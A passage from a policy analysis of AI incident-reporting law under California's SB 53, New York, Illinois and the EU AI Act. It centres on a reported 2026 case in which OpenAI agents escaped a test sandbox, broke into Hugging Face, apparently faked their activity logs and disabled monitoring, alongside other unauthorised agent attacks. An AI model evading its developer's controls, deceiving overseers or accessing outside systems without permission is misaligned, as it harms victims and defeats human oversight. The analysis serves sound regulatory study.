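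Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause, in a single incident, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
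- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first concerns a model's weights. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Event | Harm that must have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
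| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | None |

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure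 portal where members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries could be the state's best source of information on unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

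The law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records act, so the public doesn't see them directly. From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregate summary of incidents each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports.

As with the FDA's hidden reports on surgical staplers, officials may know of a problem that users don't. But secrecy is easier to justify for AI incidents, since a full account of how a model got around its controls could help someone repeat it. Cal OES may also have to keep its yearly summaries too vague to be of much use to the public, because there are so few frontier developers that any revealing detail could identify the company.

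SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. If the company then fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

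An employee can report before anybody is hurt if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. She may therefore be free to report an event that the company has no duty to report.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

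The law also provides no routine checks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction has been largely accurate so far.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define the term identically and ask for little detail.

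| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
| Kinds that require actual harm | Three of the four | Three of the four | Three of the four |
| Contents of a report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Little more than the date and a brief summary |

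A shared definition means developers don't have to classify the same event under three different tests. But an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two, so New York and Illinois provide no backup if California's threshold is too high. Illinois does add a requirement for outside audits. More states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

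### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. On 16 July it announced the breach and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were running on its models, including one it had not yet released. Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

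According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the period might not have started for weeks. Hugging Face is a technology company that knew what to look for, but a school or a small charity might have missed the intrusion.

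On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

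That is a fair description of a law about catastrophes, and Cal OES would gain little from hearing about every stolen password at an AI company. But this incident differed from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the attackers were the company's own models rather than outsiders. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, but the harm in this case was too small to count as one.

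Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, raised the broader concern that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of incident reports in California, like missing audits under New York City's hiring-software law, could have several explanations. There may have been no incidents, none may have met the threshold, or a developer may have failed to report one.

The state may have known about the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to do so.

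Even if the law had applied, the public would have learned less from it than from the two companies. OpenAI knew about the attack by 21 July, so its report would have been due by 5 August. The report would have been confidential, and the public might first have seen some trace of it in an anonymised summary in 2027.

### Applying the law to the incident

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the four categories do not apply because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The third category covers loss of control, and OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the loss counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

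The fourth category needs no injury, but it sets several conditions that must all be met.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions to get the answers to a test OpenAI had set them, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also consider the more innocent possibility that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes the condition easier to meet, but Cal OES had given its view at the hearing more than two weeks earlier.

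The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to find out whether its models would deceive the company or attack a real business. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during testing.

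Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, so the condition must require more than that, and an intrusion with limited financial harm is far from 50 deaths. But one could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without anyone's instruction is the kind of early sign the clause was meant for. Both readings are reasonable, which is a problem because the developer is the first to decide which one to use.

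The definition also depends on facts that usually take an investigation to establish, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an event shows increased risk, but a reporting law is supposed to prompt that investigation. Medical device rules avoid this problem by requiring reports of suspected harm and near misses. Under SB 53, if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no clear duty to tell the state until someone was injured.

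A report that did reach Cal OES might not have helped much either. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders needed answered after the attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether there had been similar incidents before, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A developer could leave out all of this and still comply with the rules on what a report must contain.

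OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed more cases of agents acting without authorisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from what companies disclose voluntarily. When KQED reported in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Other developers may have had none, not looked for them, or not disclosed them.

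### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. Because the framework is public, outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made this comparison in September and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

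OpenAI had published a framework in May that committed it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would put the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, and each tier would require particular precautions. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

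OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and published the results. The company described that policy as the foundation of its approach, and the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

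On the published evidence, the Midas Project has the better argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, and the tiers were part of that framework. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. If it did, it may have broken a duty to publish but not a duty to assess. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

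The complaint shows an advantage of SB 53 over New York City's audit law, under which outsiders couldn't tell who owed an audit. The Midas Project knew that OpenAI had released new models and what the company had promised to do for each one. But this kind of complaint depends on what a company has promised. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that companies are free to choose their own rules, so a developer worried about such complaints could write a vaguer framework.

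### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September. He served the company with a subpoena on September 30, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). The subpoena had more force than the requests OpenAI was getting from others. Members of Congress had demanded key records with little success. A coalition of 15 states also called for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

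On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The suit relies on two general laws, neither of which has a 50-death threshold. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

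By the complaint's account, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control during testing more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 of these cases public. These figures are allegations, and the complaint may count minor events as losses of control. Still, they suggest that a voluntary system can leave out many incidents, even at a company that had disclosed more than most of its competitors.

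OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals.

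Pusateri's first point identifies a real risk. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, so other developers may conclude that publishing nothing is safer. US law reduces this danger in aviation by restricting the use of accident reports in court. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so keeping quiet is legally risky too. Compulsory reporting would weaken the excuse that companies suffer for their honesty, because their competitors would have to file the same information.

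Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations in a way that produces a much larger sum. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking court orders that would change how the company operates. As in the Cruise case, such orders could matter more than the penalties.

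### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, a month after the attack. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

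A duty to monitor would address a weakness that a lower reporting threshold can't fix. OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until the victim called, and a law that covers only known incidents gives a company some reason not to look for them.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A year earlier, it had made a similar argument against state rules, telling the governor that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not.

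The suspicion is reasonable, but the remedy is to limit the duty to companies that can afford it. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold few start-ups would come near. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

### The governor's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom maintains the veto was right at the time.

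On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes. He asked the agency to consider, among other changes, redefining critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to cover those that companies had recently disclosed. The order also sped up work on new state rules for AI auditors.

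The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

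One recommendation is that the state set baseline safety standards instead of each company setting its own, which would change the part of SB 53 at issue in the Midas Project's complaint. A developer then couldn't lower its legal risk by promising less, but officials would have to write standards for a technology that changes faster than most regulations.

Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

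### Assembly Bill 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first major bill, Assembly Bill 1, on 7 December. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the bill's main provisions and describes the status of the Hugging Face attack under SB 53 as unclear, whereas Cal OES had said plainly that the attack did not meet the law's threshold.

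| | SB 53 | Assembly Bill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Loss of control without injury | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Reportable for incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
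| Outside oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |

Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) treats the lower harm threshold as a major issue. On its own, the lower threshold would not have brought the Hugging Face attack into any of the three categories that require harm, because nobody was hurt. It could still have affected the fourth category, which requires a model's deception to show an increased catastrophic risk. That is much easier to argue if one serious injury counts as a catastrophe. The wider list of reportable events is a more direct fix because it would not depend on this argument.

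Cal OES could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about it. With that power, the office could have asked OpenAI for information that the brief report SB 53 requires leaves out, without waiting for a lawsuit.

The 24-hour deadline is harder to defend. Arnold and Llerena want a much broader reporting duty, but they think developers could have more time to report many events, including the Hugging Face attack, so that staff can concentrate on stopping the harm. Federal regulators have dropped a one-day deadline for reporting crashes of automated cars. For cases where a quick report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice at once and the details later, which is a sensible compromise.

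Critics may also revive the complaint that regulation protects the biggest companies. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, replies in *RTFB* that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill anyway. He is mostly right, but the bill would cut the computing threshold to a tenth of its present level, so it could cover some smaller developers. Its strongest requirements would apply only to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

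Congress could override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law that would override state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody had introduced it by early December. A single national reporting system would be simpler for developers and could cover those outside California, but if Congress overrode state laws without replacing their reporting duties, the public would depend on voluntary disclosure.

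### Who will read the reports

A broader law will produce more reports, and someone has to decide which ones need action. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats this sorting as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

The report defends the basic design of SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to manage their risks while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can check. But Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the law didn't clearly require the company to supply the evidence, and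 Cal OES had little to check.

The number of reports should be manageable. Suppose that five developers each had 80 reportable incidents in a year, and that each report took 40 hours to assess:

5 × 80 × 40 = 16,000 hours

That is roughly nine full-time employees working 1,800 hours each. The time per report is far more than the federal car-safety regulator spends on a crash, but the total is small for a state the size of California.

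Finding the right nine people may be harder than paying for them, because they would have to understand the models well enough to notice what a developer had left out. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES. Another co-writer has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

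## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

California's law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. In Europe, the company did notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The duty to report comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has separate rules for finished products and for the models behind them.

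| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Examples | Software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans | The most capable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Who receives the report | A national authority where the incident happened | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
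| Where the details are | The article itself and draft guidance | A voluntary Code of Practice and a template |

A provider is the company that develops a system or model and offers it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a deployer. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's current threshold.

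### What counts as a serious incident

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) sets out the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
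- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is injured. For example, hiring software that rejected older applicants in breach of EU equality law could qualify. The American laws on frontier developers do not cover such breaches.

Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, a system causes harm directly if the harm would not have happened without it. It causes harm indirectly if, for example, it wrongly marks someone as a bad credit risk and a bank then refuses them a loan. The guidance would exclude harm from uses that the provider neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen. It lists misclassifications and large drops in accuracy as examples of incidents, so a system can cause an incident without visibly breaking down.

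The reporting deadlines depend on the harm. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the deadlines for high-risk systems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Code of Practice by the law firm act legal, lists those for models.

| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
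| Widespread infringement of laws that protect individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Unlike California's law, the five-day rule covers stolen weights even if nobody is injured.

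For high-risk systems, these deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of the incident. National authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

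### What developers of general-purpose models must report

Article 55 requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It gives little further detail, but the Code of Practice does. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI did in 2025, or comply in another way.

| Report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within the deadlines above | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do |
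| Updates | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | New information |
| Final | Within 60 days of the resolution | All of the above, an analysis of the root cause, and any related patterns found in monitoring, including near misses |

The root-cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. California's law requires far less, so European officials should be able to learn much more about how an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened.

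A developer doesn't need to know everything when it files the first report, but it must record what is missing. It can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, so it doesn't have to file a separate report for every conversation affected by the same fault. It must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal suggests that the template should clearly show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

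Signatories to the Code also recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this gives companies less reason to interpret the threshold narrowly when a case is unclear. The provision probably helps, but it is weaker than the protection in American aviation, where the law keeps certain accident reports out of damages suits. A claimant can still use the facts in a company's report, even if the report is not an admission.

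### A wrong diagnosis

Suppose software misreads a scan on 1 March, a doctor relies on the reading and sends the patient home, and the patient needs emergency surgery on 10 March. The hospital reviews the case on 20 March, suspects the software, and tells the provider on 22 March. On 25 March, the provider's engineers conclude that the software probably contributed.

The draft guidance gives a very similar case as an example of indirect harm, so the doctor's decision does not break the causal link. An injury that puts someone in hospital counts as serious. The hospital must promptly tell the provider, which must then tell the authority.

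Under Article 73, the provider would have to report on 25 March, when it found a link reasonably likely. Even if its engineers had not reached a conclusion, it would have to report within 15 days of when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" became aware of the incident. The article does not specify when the deployer's knowledge counts, so the deadline could be 4 April, counting from the hospital's review, or 6 April, counting from the message to the provider. The article also does not define awareness, so a provider might argue that an unread complaint did not start the 15-day period.

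If the patient had died, the provider would have to report as soon as it suspected a link, perhaps on 22 March. The latest date would be 1 April, or 30 March if the time limit ran from when the hospital knew.

Most of this would not apply to software that reads scans, because it is normally a medical device. Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since the EU's medical device law already covers deaths and injuries. The provider would report the patient's injury under that law. It might also have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the software missed disease more often in one ethnic group and this broke anti-discrimination law.

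Now suppose that the doctor had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead. Who should report depends on what the doctor used:

| What the doctor used | Who reports the injury | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| A medical device | The device's manufacturer | The authority for medical devices |
| A general-purpose chatbot | The developer of its model, if the model has systemic risk | The AI Office |
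| A diagnostic device built on another company's model | The device's manufacturer, and possibly the model's developer | The authority for medical devices, and possibly the AI Office |

A chatbot developer would have 15 days to report the injury, or 10 if the patient died. The developer might argue that it never intended its chatbot to diagnose patients, but it could hardly claim that such use was unforeseeable.

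The developer's bigger problem would be finding out what happened to the patient. It may have the conversation, but the hospital knows the outcome and has no clear duty to tell the developer of a chatbot that isn't a high-risk system. The Code partly addresses this by committing developers to look for incidents themselves. Hennis notes that the Code's suggested methods include monitoring public forums and social media, which could reveal a case that the patient described online but not one that nobody connected with the chatbot.

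### What the digital omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the digital omnibus. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
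| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. But the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act will not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A company could sell new copies of an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without taking on the reporting duty. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

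The omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. Providers will report incidents involving these systems to the AI Office instead of a national authority. According to the omnibus's introductory text, officials enforcing either the AI Act or the platform law can use information collected under the other law only if the company agrees.

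The guidance on Article 73 is late too. The Act required it by August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft that September, with consultation open until 7 November. It is unclear whether the Commission has since published a final version.

The duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not delay it. Providers of models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

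### Which incidents OpenAI reported

A company will sometimes report an incident in which nobody was hurt, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. The attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and the agents' access to customer data may have broken EU privacy law. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

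The Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had already released some of the models involved, and the Code's incident commitments cover a model's whole life. But an attack by an unreleased model alone might fall outside the Act, even though such a model may be a company's most capable.

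A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

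Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German-language wiki as a message board. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned an incident report from OpenAI while discussing the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis took this to mean a report on the wiki, as did Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the contradiction.

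Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the legal threshold, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only deal informally with model developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have the company withdraw or recall it.

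The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company can also be fined for giving the office misleading information or refusing access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office.

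In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the requests followed the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these attacks, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), so the companies may contest any penalty.

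The Commission has also raised the possibility of recalls, but has announced no fine or recall so far. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in September. In July The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 staff, a small number for supervising dozens of companies but perhaps enough to assess a few serious incidents thoroughly.

### Complaints, alerts and whistleblowers

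The AI Office does not have to rely on companies' reports, because the Act also gives outsiders and employees ways to alert the authorities.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act |
| Article 89 | Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model | A suspected breach by the model's developer |
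| Article 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that should count as having systemic risk |
| Whistleblower tool | People who know of a breach through their work | A suspected breach of the Act |

Complaints under Article 85 go to a national authority, but the AI Office can act on those about systems it supervises. The patient in the earlier example could complain, but she would have to give reasons to think a company broke the Act. A wrong diagnosis is not in itself a breach, and the company would probably hold the evidence of a breach.

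Companies that build on a model are better placed to notice a fault, because they may see it recur among many customers. Their complaints must describe the facts and identify the rules they think the developer broke. However, a small company may hesitate to accuse the developer if its whole product depends on that developer's model.

The scientific panel can issue alerts before anyone is harmed, so it could warn of dangers that never become reportable incidents. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

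The whistleblower tool lets people contact the AI Office anonymously, so the office could learn of an incident that a company had decided not to report. Unlike the special protections in California's SB 53, the tool is not limited to staff who work on safety risks. EU law also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but this protection may be hard to enforce for an employee in San Francisco.

### Near misses, confidentiality and remedies

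Sidhu and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for relying mainly on harm that has already happened. If diagnostic software gives a wrong diagnosis and a doctor notices in time to prevent harm, the provider does not have to report it, even if the same software is about to mislead another doctor.

Hennis replies that the Code of Practice uses near misses in other ways. Developers must consider them when identifying risks. After a near miss, they may also have to reassess their safety framework or update the model report they send to the AI Office. This is a good answer for general-purpose models, but developers still decide which near misses matter. Makers of high-risk systems have no equivalent commitment under the Code.

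Incident reports are also confidential, so the public generally learns of an incident from the company, the victim or a journalist. As with California's reports, there are good reasons to keep technical details secret, and companies may be more candid if competitors can't read their reports. But these reasons don't justify hiding a report's existence. The Commission could publish the date and subject of each report without revealing how an attack worked. That would have shown whether OpenAI reported the wiki and how long it took.

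The Act gives victims no right to compensation either. Authorities have to take complaints into account but don't have to decide whether a particular person deserves a remedy. The usual reply is that this is a matter for liability law, which the EU has strengthened. New product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, they can also presume that a product caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely. These rules should help the patient in the example, provided she finds out that her doctor relied on software.

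## Outside audits and investigations of frontier AI developers

An incident report covers a failure that the developer has noticed. An auditor can also look for failures that the developer missed or kept quiet about, but needs access to the company's records, staff and models. So far, frontier developers in the United States have mostly granted this access voluntarily. From 2028, Illinois will require them to hire an auditor. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to use one.

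### What an auditor would check

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that it will test each new model for hacking skills and hold back any model that scores above a certain limit until it has added safeguards. An auditor could check this promise in several ways:

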